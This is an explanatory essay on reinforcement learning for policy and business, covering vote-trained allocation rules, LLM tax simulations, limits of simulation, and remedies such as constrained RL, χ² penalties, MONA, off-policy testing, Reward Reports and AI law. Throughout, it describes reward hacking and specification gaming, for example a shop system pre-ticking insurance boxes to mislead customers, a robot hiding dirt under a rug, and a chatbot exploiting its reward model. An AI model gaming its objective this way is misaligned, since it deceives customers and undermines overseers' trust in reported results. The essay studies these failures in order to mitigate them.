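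Suppose the richer player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three traditional rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

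The richer player contributed 5 coins, so only the libertarian rule repays her. The other two rules give her a reason to stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone. To be popular, a rule has to share the money while keeping her willing to contribute.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. An RL system then learned a rule that maximised the networks' predicted votes. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which rule to play under again for money.

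| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| People trained for about an hour to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The learned rule was close to liberal egalitarian, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore helped players who started with less and penalised free riders. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it got 47.4 per cent of the vote against the plain liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

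A majority can approve a rule that treats a minority badly. If a rule takes five coins from one player and gives one to each of the other three, it can win 75 per cent of the vote even though the group loses two coins. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective. They consider the danger less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority.

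The richer player also had some protection because the others lost out when it stopped contributing. Many minorities lack this protection because nobody needs their cooperation. In another version, Koster and colleagues trained the system on simulated players who cared only about their own returns. With unequal starting amounts, it learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players suffered too. Overall, 57.2 per cent of 736 people preferred the original learned rule.

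The system could win votes only by changing the payouts, but a government system that also wrote election messages could win them by persuasion. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) add in *Deep mechanism design* that training on votes captures only a limited form of democracy, since it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected officials to decide whether to adopt anything the method produces.

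### Economies of language models

More recent simulations replace the simple workers with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of a small Llama model different skills and biographies based on US census data. Each copy chose its working hours. Another copy acted as the planner and adjusted the tax rates after each tax year of 128 steps. They call this in-context RL because the planner's prompt listed earlier taxes and the welfare that followed. The model's parameters never changed, so the planner is closer to a language-model agent with a prompted goal than to the AI Economist.

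The detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that the planner's taxes improve on Saez solutions. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93 per cent over current US rates, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The tuned schedule also did better with three brackets. However, the researchers obtained it by adjusting the planner's own solution, which gave it an advantage.

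These large percentages mean little by themselves. If a welfare score rises from 10 to 20, the gain is 100 per cent. Adding 80 to both scores doesn't change anyone's preferences, but it reduces the gain to 11 per cent.

The welfare scores with seven brackets also depended on the characters' opinions. One worker, a startup founder, felt that higher taxes punished success. Any worker dissatisfied with the taxes received a penalty meant to be large enough to halve its utility. A planner could therefore raise its score by pleasing characters whose views came from a prompt, and different biographies might have made a different tax look best.

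Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good schedule appeared and drifted when a bad one won. One small language model played every part, so the runs are more useful as illustrations of majority rule than as evidence about real voters.

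### Why success in a simulator may not carry over

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people adjust to the new rules. Suppose a country taxes €100 million of high incomes at 40 per cent and collects €40 million. Tax rates hardly moved in the years its records cover, and in those records people appear to barely respond to taxes. A system trained on them predicts that a 50 per cent rate will bring in €50 million. But once people realise that the system resets the rates every year, they have a new reason to shift bonuses from one year to another. If taxable income falls to €75 million, the higher rate collects only €37.5 million.

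The AI Economist only partly escapes the Lucas critique. Zheng and colleagues claim that it escapes because its workers adapt to every new tax, but the workers can only take actions the researchers programmed, in pursuit of a utility function the researchers wrote. The uncertainty therefore comes from the design of the simulator instead of the historical data. Rawat similarly warns that the welfare ranking of the learned taxes depends on people having no responses outside the model.

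Comparing more tax schedules can make errors in the simulator more damaging. Suppose 1,000 schedules would all score 100 in reality, and the simulator's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5. The schedule that looks best will score about 116 in the simulator but still 100 in reality. With a billion schedules, the top simulated score would be about 130. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as comparing billions of designs. Similar schedules would share many of the same errors, so the real effect should be smaller, but the top score would still be too high.

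A learner can also choose a schedule that is worse than the one it replaces, because an imperfect simulator can rank the two in the wrong order. High predictive accuracy doesn't prevent this, and a short list of options doesn't guarantee safety either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact formula for the longest horizon, 1/(1 − γ), at which large reversals are impossible. If the best possible year is worth 1, and a reversal counts as large when it exceeds 1 in both the simulator and reality, the limit is

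H = 1 + 1/√δ

where δ is the simulator's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. An error of 1 per cent allows a horizon of 11 years, and an error of 10 per cent allows about four. Reforms to schools or pensions take decades to show their full effects. This is a worst-case limit, so a longer horizon doesn't mean that a reversal will occur.

Democratic AI is the most encouraging evidence that results from simulation can carry over, because a rule trained on imitations of people won the votes of real people. The version that assumed selfish players failed when players started with unequal amounts, which shows how much the result depended on realistic simulated players. When everyone started with the same amount, the two versions did about equally well.

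Imitations have a weakness too, because they copy people who were living under an older rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which designers need good models of people to find a good rule, but need people to live under that rule to build the models. They report on a later method that starts with random rules, collects votes from real players, retrains and repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that beat strong human-designed ones. This is practical in a 20-minute game, but no country could start with a random tax code and revise it seven times. People might also change their behaviour to get a better deal if they knew it was training the system.

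*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) proposes to train language models by RL in DSGE simulators and then apply a stricter test, using economic models they haven't seen and shocks from real events. DSGE models are systems of equations that central banks use to study how households and firms respond to shocks. One hypothesis is that training in several economic models makes a policy more robust but can't remove the errors in those models.

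### What governments use now

No government is publicly known to set taxes, benefits or interest rates by RL, though a ministry could test such a system without announcing it. Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research of this kind was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

The closest well-documented case is Eva, a contextual bandit that Greece's border authorities used in the summer of 2020 to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have. Eva had advantages that a tax planner lacks, since test results came back within days and few people object to finding infections. Officials used Eva's estimates to help decide which countries' travellers should face stricter entry rules, but made those decisions themselves.

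Governments commonly use microsimulation to assess changes to taxes and benefits. The European Commission maintains one such model, EUROMOD, which calculates what a sample of households would pay and receive under current and proposed rules. Ministers then choose among the proposals. At most central banks, a committee sets interest rates after looking at forecasts from several models.

Public bodies also use predictive models to decide whom to inspect, and some police forces have used them to plan patrols. The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and it counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled this discriminatory. The model only selected claims for checking, but officials then ordered thousands of parents to repay everything they had received, often because of small mistakes.

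## Remedies in design, testing and oversight

When the shop's system ticked the insurance box in advance, it earned €400 more a week and misled 295 more customers. The owners could ban pre-ticked boxes, but a system that designs web pages may find another way to sell unwanted insurance, so a more general remedy is to limit the harm itself.

### Limits on harm

Constrained RL maximises reward while keeping harm within a limit, such as the shop's limit on false price claims. Engineers usually enforce the limit by putting a price λ (lambda) on harm, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

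L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Here J(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected harm and d is the limit on that harm. The system learns a policy that maximizes L. Meanwhile, the training software raises λ when expected harm exceeds d and lowers it, but never below zero, when expected harm is less than d.

Suppose the limit is 50 mistaken purchases a week, and λ moves by 0.2 cents for each purchase above or below it. With the box ticked there are 300, so λ rises by 50 cents a week. After three weeks λ is €1.50. Ticking the box stops being profitable at €1.36, so the system now leaves it empty. Mistaken purchases fall to five a week, and λ drops by 9 cents a week until ticking the box is profitable again. In the long run the system ticks the box in about 15 per cent of weeks and misleads an average of 50 customers a week. The owners may have meant 50 as the most they could tolerate,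 but a system that maximises profit gains nothing by staying below the limit.

With this method, the owners don't have to decide in advance what honesty is worth in euros. But if the shop counts only customers who complain, the system can meet the limit by hiding the complaints form.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tests a constraint where the count is perfect. A simulated robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. Its sensor rewards it for every square that doesn't look dirty, so it can carry dirt to the bin or just put a rug over it. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered nothing. Osei then charged it two points for each patch it covered and for any dirt it was still holding at the end. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of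 the four patches. In this small world, the breaches measure the gap between the proxy and the true objective exactly:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + breaches

If the software stopped the robot after K breaches, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the sensor gain.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the second robot also learned from 20 recorded runs of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, the software accidentally overwrote these recordings, and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's. The second robot also ended its test run still holding a patch of dirt, one of the two tricks the penalties were meant to stop.

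Outside a gridworld, nobody can list every way a system could exploit its objective. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained RL only moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints and weights. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) adds that penalties require the system to estimate which actions might be harmful, and that it can be hard to know which action in a sequence is the crucial one.

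Constraints are most convincing for physical quantities. According to Gilbert and colleagues, when Google used RL to cool its data centres, two layers of checks kept the system within safety limits that human operators had set.

### Several aims kept apart

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system should receive a separate score for each aim. The people in charge can then see the trade-offs, choose among them, and use rules that no weighted sum can express.

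Suppose the shop has three possible policies, with profit and trust each scored out of 10. The first scores 10 for profit and 0 for trust, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. Owners who want at least 3 of each would choose the third, but a weighted sum never selects it. With equal weights, the third policy scores 4 and the others score 5, and unequal weights raise one of the others above 5. Alternating weekly between the first two policies would average 5 on both aims, but in half the weeks customers would have no reason to trust the shop.

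Scoring each aim separately makes it harder to hide a value judgement in a formula, as the AI Economist did when it multiplied equality by output. But someone still has to choose how to combine the scores, and any aim that nobody listed won't be scored.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Engineers write a reward with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and four co-authors propose that a system should treat the written reward as evidence about the aim:

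P(aim | written reward) ∝ P(aim) × exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the written reward would have served that aim in the setting the designer had in mind, and β is how competent the system assumes the designer is.

Suppose the engineers chose profit as the reward when the system could only pick among three discounts. They would have chosen it whether or not the owners objected to false prices, so the reward is no evidence of the owners' views on them. Later, the system becomes able to write page text, including false prices. A false price would earn €100, and it seems equally plausible that the owners would pay €0, €50 or €500 to avoid one. A cautious system plans for the worst case, a net loss of €400, and doesn't show false prices.

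Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested this on small grid maps with lava that the designer had never considered, and their agent mostly avoided it. In a shop, the same caution could rule out harmless novelties, such as a new style of product photograph. The method also assumes that the reward worked well in the original setting. If the system could tick the insurance box from the start and the engineers forgot about it, the method would treat ticking the box as acceptable.

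### Staying close to a trusted policy

Most companies already have a policy they trust to some degree, such as their old software or the habits of their staff. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to this base policy. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Unlike the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues, this one does not count tiny disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, or absurd policies that training would never reach.

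In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The hacking policy parks cars on the ramp for ever, which human drivers hardly ever do, so the correlation tells us nothing about it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for leaving familiar territory:

maximise J(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(π) is now the proxy reward, and r and σ are its correlation with the true reward and its standard deviation, both under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions is from the base policy's. If the old system showed a countdown clock to one customer in ten and the new one shows it to everybody, χ² is 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. If the old system showed it to one in a thousand, χ² is 999. Developers of language models normally use a different measure, the KL divergence, which would be 2.3 and 6.9 in these two cases and so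 discourages rare behaviour much less.

The method comes with a guarantee. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, but a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain.

It also matters that χ² covers situations as well as actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, which looks like a small change, and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. (Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the roles that Pan and colleagues gave the two aims, so health is now the true reward and saving money the proxy.)

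The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
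| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Maximising the proxy alone was disastrous in every task, and adding the χ² penalty prevented this. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the epidemic task it achieved only 11 per cent, perhaps because the best policy there is very different from the base policy. For the chatbot, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, and found that training could exploit that model too.

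These results are the strongest evidence for any of the design remedies, although they make the method look a little better than it is. For each penalty, the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a company usually can't measure. A company would also have to estimate r, for example by asking people to judge a few hundred of the old system's decisions.

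A base policy can also be flawed. If a lender has never served a group, χ² is infinite for any policy that lends to its members, so the penalty prevents the exploration that would correct the lender's mistake. Similarly, staying close to the recruiters' decisions in the hiring study would have kept the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees low.

### Doubting the reward, or the distant future

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a system that gives less weight to a reward when the system's own value estimates disagree or when human raters disagree. The paper claims up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents, based on small grid tasks with simulated raters.

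The method assumes that errors in the reward grow with uncertainty. This is plausible for a robot hand that only seems to grasp an object, since some raters will notice. It doesn't hold for the insurance box, where profit rises by €400 according to every model and every accountant.

In ordinary RL, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, even if nobody understands how it helped. Under MONA, a method that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for later. The video app would recommend Video Y, which changes the user's tastes, only if the overseer approved of that change. In small experiments, MONA prevented hacks that needed several steps. It can't prevent one-step hacks such as the misleading title of Video Z, and it gives up good long-term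 plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good.

### Testing a policy on old records

Before a company releases a new policy, it can estimate from its records how that policy would have performed. Suppose the shop has been offering a discount to a random 10 per cent of customers. In 1,000 records, the 100 customers with a discount brought in €8 each on average, and the other 900 brought in €5. The shop wants to know what would happen if it offered the discount to half of its customers.

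Importance weighting counts each record more or less heavily, depending on how much more often the new policy would take the recorded action:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / b(aᵢ|sᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here π is the new policy's probability of the action in record i, b is the old policy's probability, and rᵢ is the reward. Records with a discount get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The estimate is (100 × 5 × 8 + 900 × 0.56 × 5)/1,000, or about €6.50 per customer. No customer had to take part in a trial to produce it.

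The method fails when the new policy acts unlike the old one. If the shop had never offered 30 per cent off, it would have no records to weight. Long sequences of decisions are also a problem, because the weights multiply. If the new policy makes 18 decisions about each person, and the old policy would have made the same choice half the time, only one record in 262,144 matches the new policy on all 18. The estimate may then depend on a few people.

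The old policy's probabilities also have to be right. If staff had given discounts to customers who seemed about to leave but hadn't recorded that impression, the discount would appear to drive customers away.

### The sepsis case

The best-known example is the "AI Clinician", which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system learned from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and chose among 25 combinations of doses of the two every four hours. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, which is much closer to the true objective than clicks or profit usually are.

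On a second database of about 79,000 admissions, the learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, and deaths were lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice. Testing on a separate database was good practice because the researchers had picked the best of 500 candidate policies, and its lead over the others could have been due to chance.

Critics doubted that the records could support the conclusion. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) reviewed the advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made clinical sense. Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that such estimates may rest on very few patients and that doctors act on information missing from the data. A doctor may give a large dose because a patient looks sicker than the recorded measurements indicate. If that patient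 dies, the large dose looks harmful in the records. Patients whose treatment matched a policy of smaller doses then look well treated, when they were simply less ill.

Later work has been more careful but has not settled the matter. In 2022 members of the original team defined four kinds of hazardous decision. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors did in three of the four categories, and revising its reward made it safer still, though this was again a study of old records. In a 2023 experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed cases on a screen. The system's advice changed what they prescribed, and adding a simple explanation made no further difference. Having a doctor review each decision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Gilbert and colleagues cite another study, in which doctors deferred more often to a wrong recommendation when it came with a paragraph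 of reasoning.

A 2025 study in *JAMA* examined the narrower question of when to start one drug, vasopressin. The learned rule would have started it in 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. Patients whose treatment resembled the rule were less likely to die. Fewer decisions make the estimate more reliable, but unrecorded differences between patients could still explain the result. Only a randomised trial could show that following either system's advice saves lives.

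### Releasing in stages

A company can limit the damage from a bad estimate by releasing a policy gradually. It first runs the policy in shadow mode, where the software makes recommendations but decisions still follow the old policy. It then applies the new policy to a small random group, compares the group's outcomes with everyone else's, and expands the policy's use only if the results are good.

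The comparison has to include the true objective, or something closer to it than the reward. OpenAI's small trial of its flattering chatbot lacked such a measure. Each week, the shop could ask staff to judge a random 200 of the system's decisions and check whether they still approve of the ones with high profit. In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated tasks, this kind of correlation was positive under the base policy and broke down once training had maximised the proxy, so a fall would be a useful warning.

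Releasing a new policy to a small group of customers can miss small harms. If the policy raises the share of customers who complain from 2 to 3 per cent, the shop needs about 3,800 customers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Detecting slow harms also takes time, because customers take weeks to form a habit such as waiting for discounts. The shop can keep some customers on the old policy for months as a comparison, but they will miss any benefits of the new one.

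Comparing two groups doesn't reveal harms that affect both equally. If rival shops respond to the new prices, for example, customers on the old policy feel the effects too. Withdrawing a policy also doesn't always undo its effects, as the experiment with X's feed suggested.

### Reward Reports

Some harms reach people whom the company isn't watching, so Gilbert and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see how a system works. Their white paper identifies four design choices that can shift risk onto other people. They illustrate the choices mostly with self-driving cars and give each risk a name:

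| Choice | What can go wrong | Their name for the risk |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | A car that looks only seconds ahead slams on the brakes at stop signs, and one that looks miles ahead crawls along to save fuel | Inappropriate flow |
| What earns reward | An agent that should cross a maze goes around it | Reward hacking |
| What the system can observe | A car that watches only the road surface leaves pedestrians to look after their own safety | Regulatory capture |
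| How several learners interact | Cars that minimise travel time crowd out human drivers | Goodhart's law |

The examples are clearer than the names. "Regulatory capture", for instance, normally means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control.

A Reward Report documents these choices in six parts: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, the implementation, the tests, and plans for maintenance. In the shop's report, the second part would list weekly profit as the performance metric. It would also list "oversight metrics" that the company watches, such as mistaken insurance purchases, and explain why they aren't part of the reward. Other parts would state how a customer can contest a decision and which alternative rewards the engineers rejected.

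The last part lists "update triggers", events that require the company to revisit the report. For the shop, a trigger might be more than 50 mistaken purchases in a week or a request from a consumer group. A changelog records what the company changed and why. Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the main difference from older kinds of documentation, which describe a model once, when its developers finish it.

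Example reports cover a game-playing program, a film recommender, a traffic simulator and BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta's engineers helped with the BlenderBot 3 report, which includes questions that a description of the model alone would leave out, such as which outputs would make the company take the chatbot offline and who could veto its use.

There is little sign that anyone else has adopted the idea. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation* teaches it in an online course, but Nathan Lambert, one of the inventors, wrote that section. He writes there that companies are largely unregulated, so the work of documentation falls on the public. Gilbert and colleagues advertised on their project site for interns to produce more reports, and the site lists no outside users. No company or regulator is publicly known to require such a report.

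One reason may be legal risk. Gilbert and colleagues describe the reports as "design receipts" that people harmed by a system could use in court. A frank report lists known failures, so a company's lawyers would probably prefer a vague one. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be least informative about the most dangerous systems.

### What the law requires

For high-risk systems, Annex IV of the EU's AI Act requires developers to document the main design choices, including what the system is designed to optimise for. They must also manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and monitor the system after release. If a system keeps learning in use, they have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its data, as in the lender and police patrol examples. A 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August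 2028.

The public won't see most of this documentation. Developers must show it to the authorities on request, but a public database gives only a short description of each system's purpose and operating logic. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A shop that uses RL to set discounts or a social media feed would normally fall outside it.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems, including feeds, in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their systems create and pay for independent audits every year. A list of parameters might show that a feed uses predicted replies, but not how many replies justify showing someone an upsetting post.

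American law is patchier, and its best-known audit requirement is a New York City law. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly independent bias audit. If a tool selects 8 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, the audit reports a ratio of 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to examine what the tool maximises. Researchers who checked 391 employers in early 2024 found only 18 published audits. Employers decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

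Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, came closer to requiring companies to disclose a system's objective. It required companies that use AI for important decisions to write impact assessments covering the system's purpose and the metrics used to evaluate it. The legislature later delayed the law. The metric used to evaluate a system can also differ from the reward used to train it, so a company could describe the metric without mentioning the reward.

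These laws mostly regulate paperwork. New York, for example, requires sellers to give notice of personalised prices, but not to disclose what the algorithm maximises. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements was unusual because it set numerical targets for the ad system's results.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can argue that a reward is a trade secret, which rivals could copy and people could exploit. Exploitation is the more serious worry, because publishing a reward shows outsiders what to aim for. For example, writers provoke arguments when they know that a feed rewards replies. But Pinterest published its full formula, and a company could publish the terms of a reward while giving the weights only to a regulator.

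Small firms can fairly object to the cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. Industry critics called these estimates far too low. The burden also depends on how often a system changes. A report on the hotel chain's policy, with its three discounts, would need only a page or two, but a platform that runs hundreds of experiments a month couldn't write a new report for each. Update triggers help by limiting revisions to changes that affect people.

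A third objection is that people pursue bad metrics too. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The recruiters in the hiring study also did worse than the algorithms at picking people the company would hire. If the law burdens only software, a company might return to human decisions that are worse and harder to inspect.

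This is a good argument against comparing an algorithm with a perfect human, but it doesn't justify secrecy about the objective. Customers with unwanted insurance are equally badly off whether an RL system or a sales manager's bonus scheme caused it, so a disclosure rule could cover both. Investigators can also change an RL system's reward and run it again to see what effect the reward had, which they can't do with a sales team.
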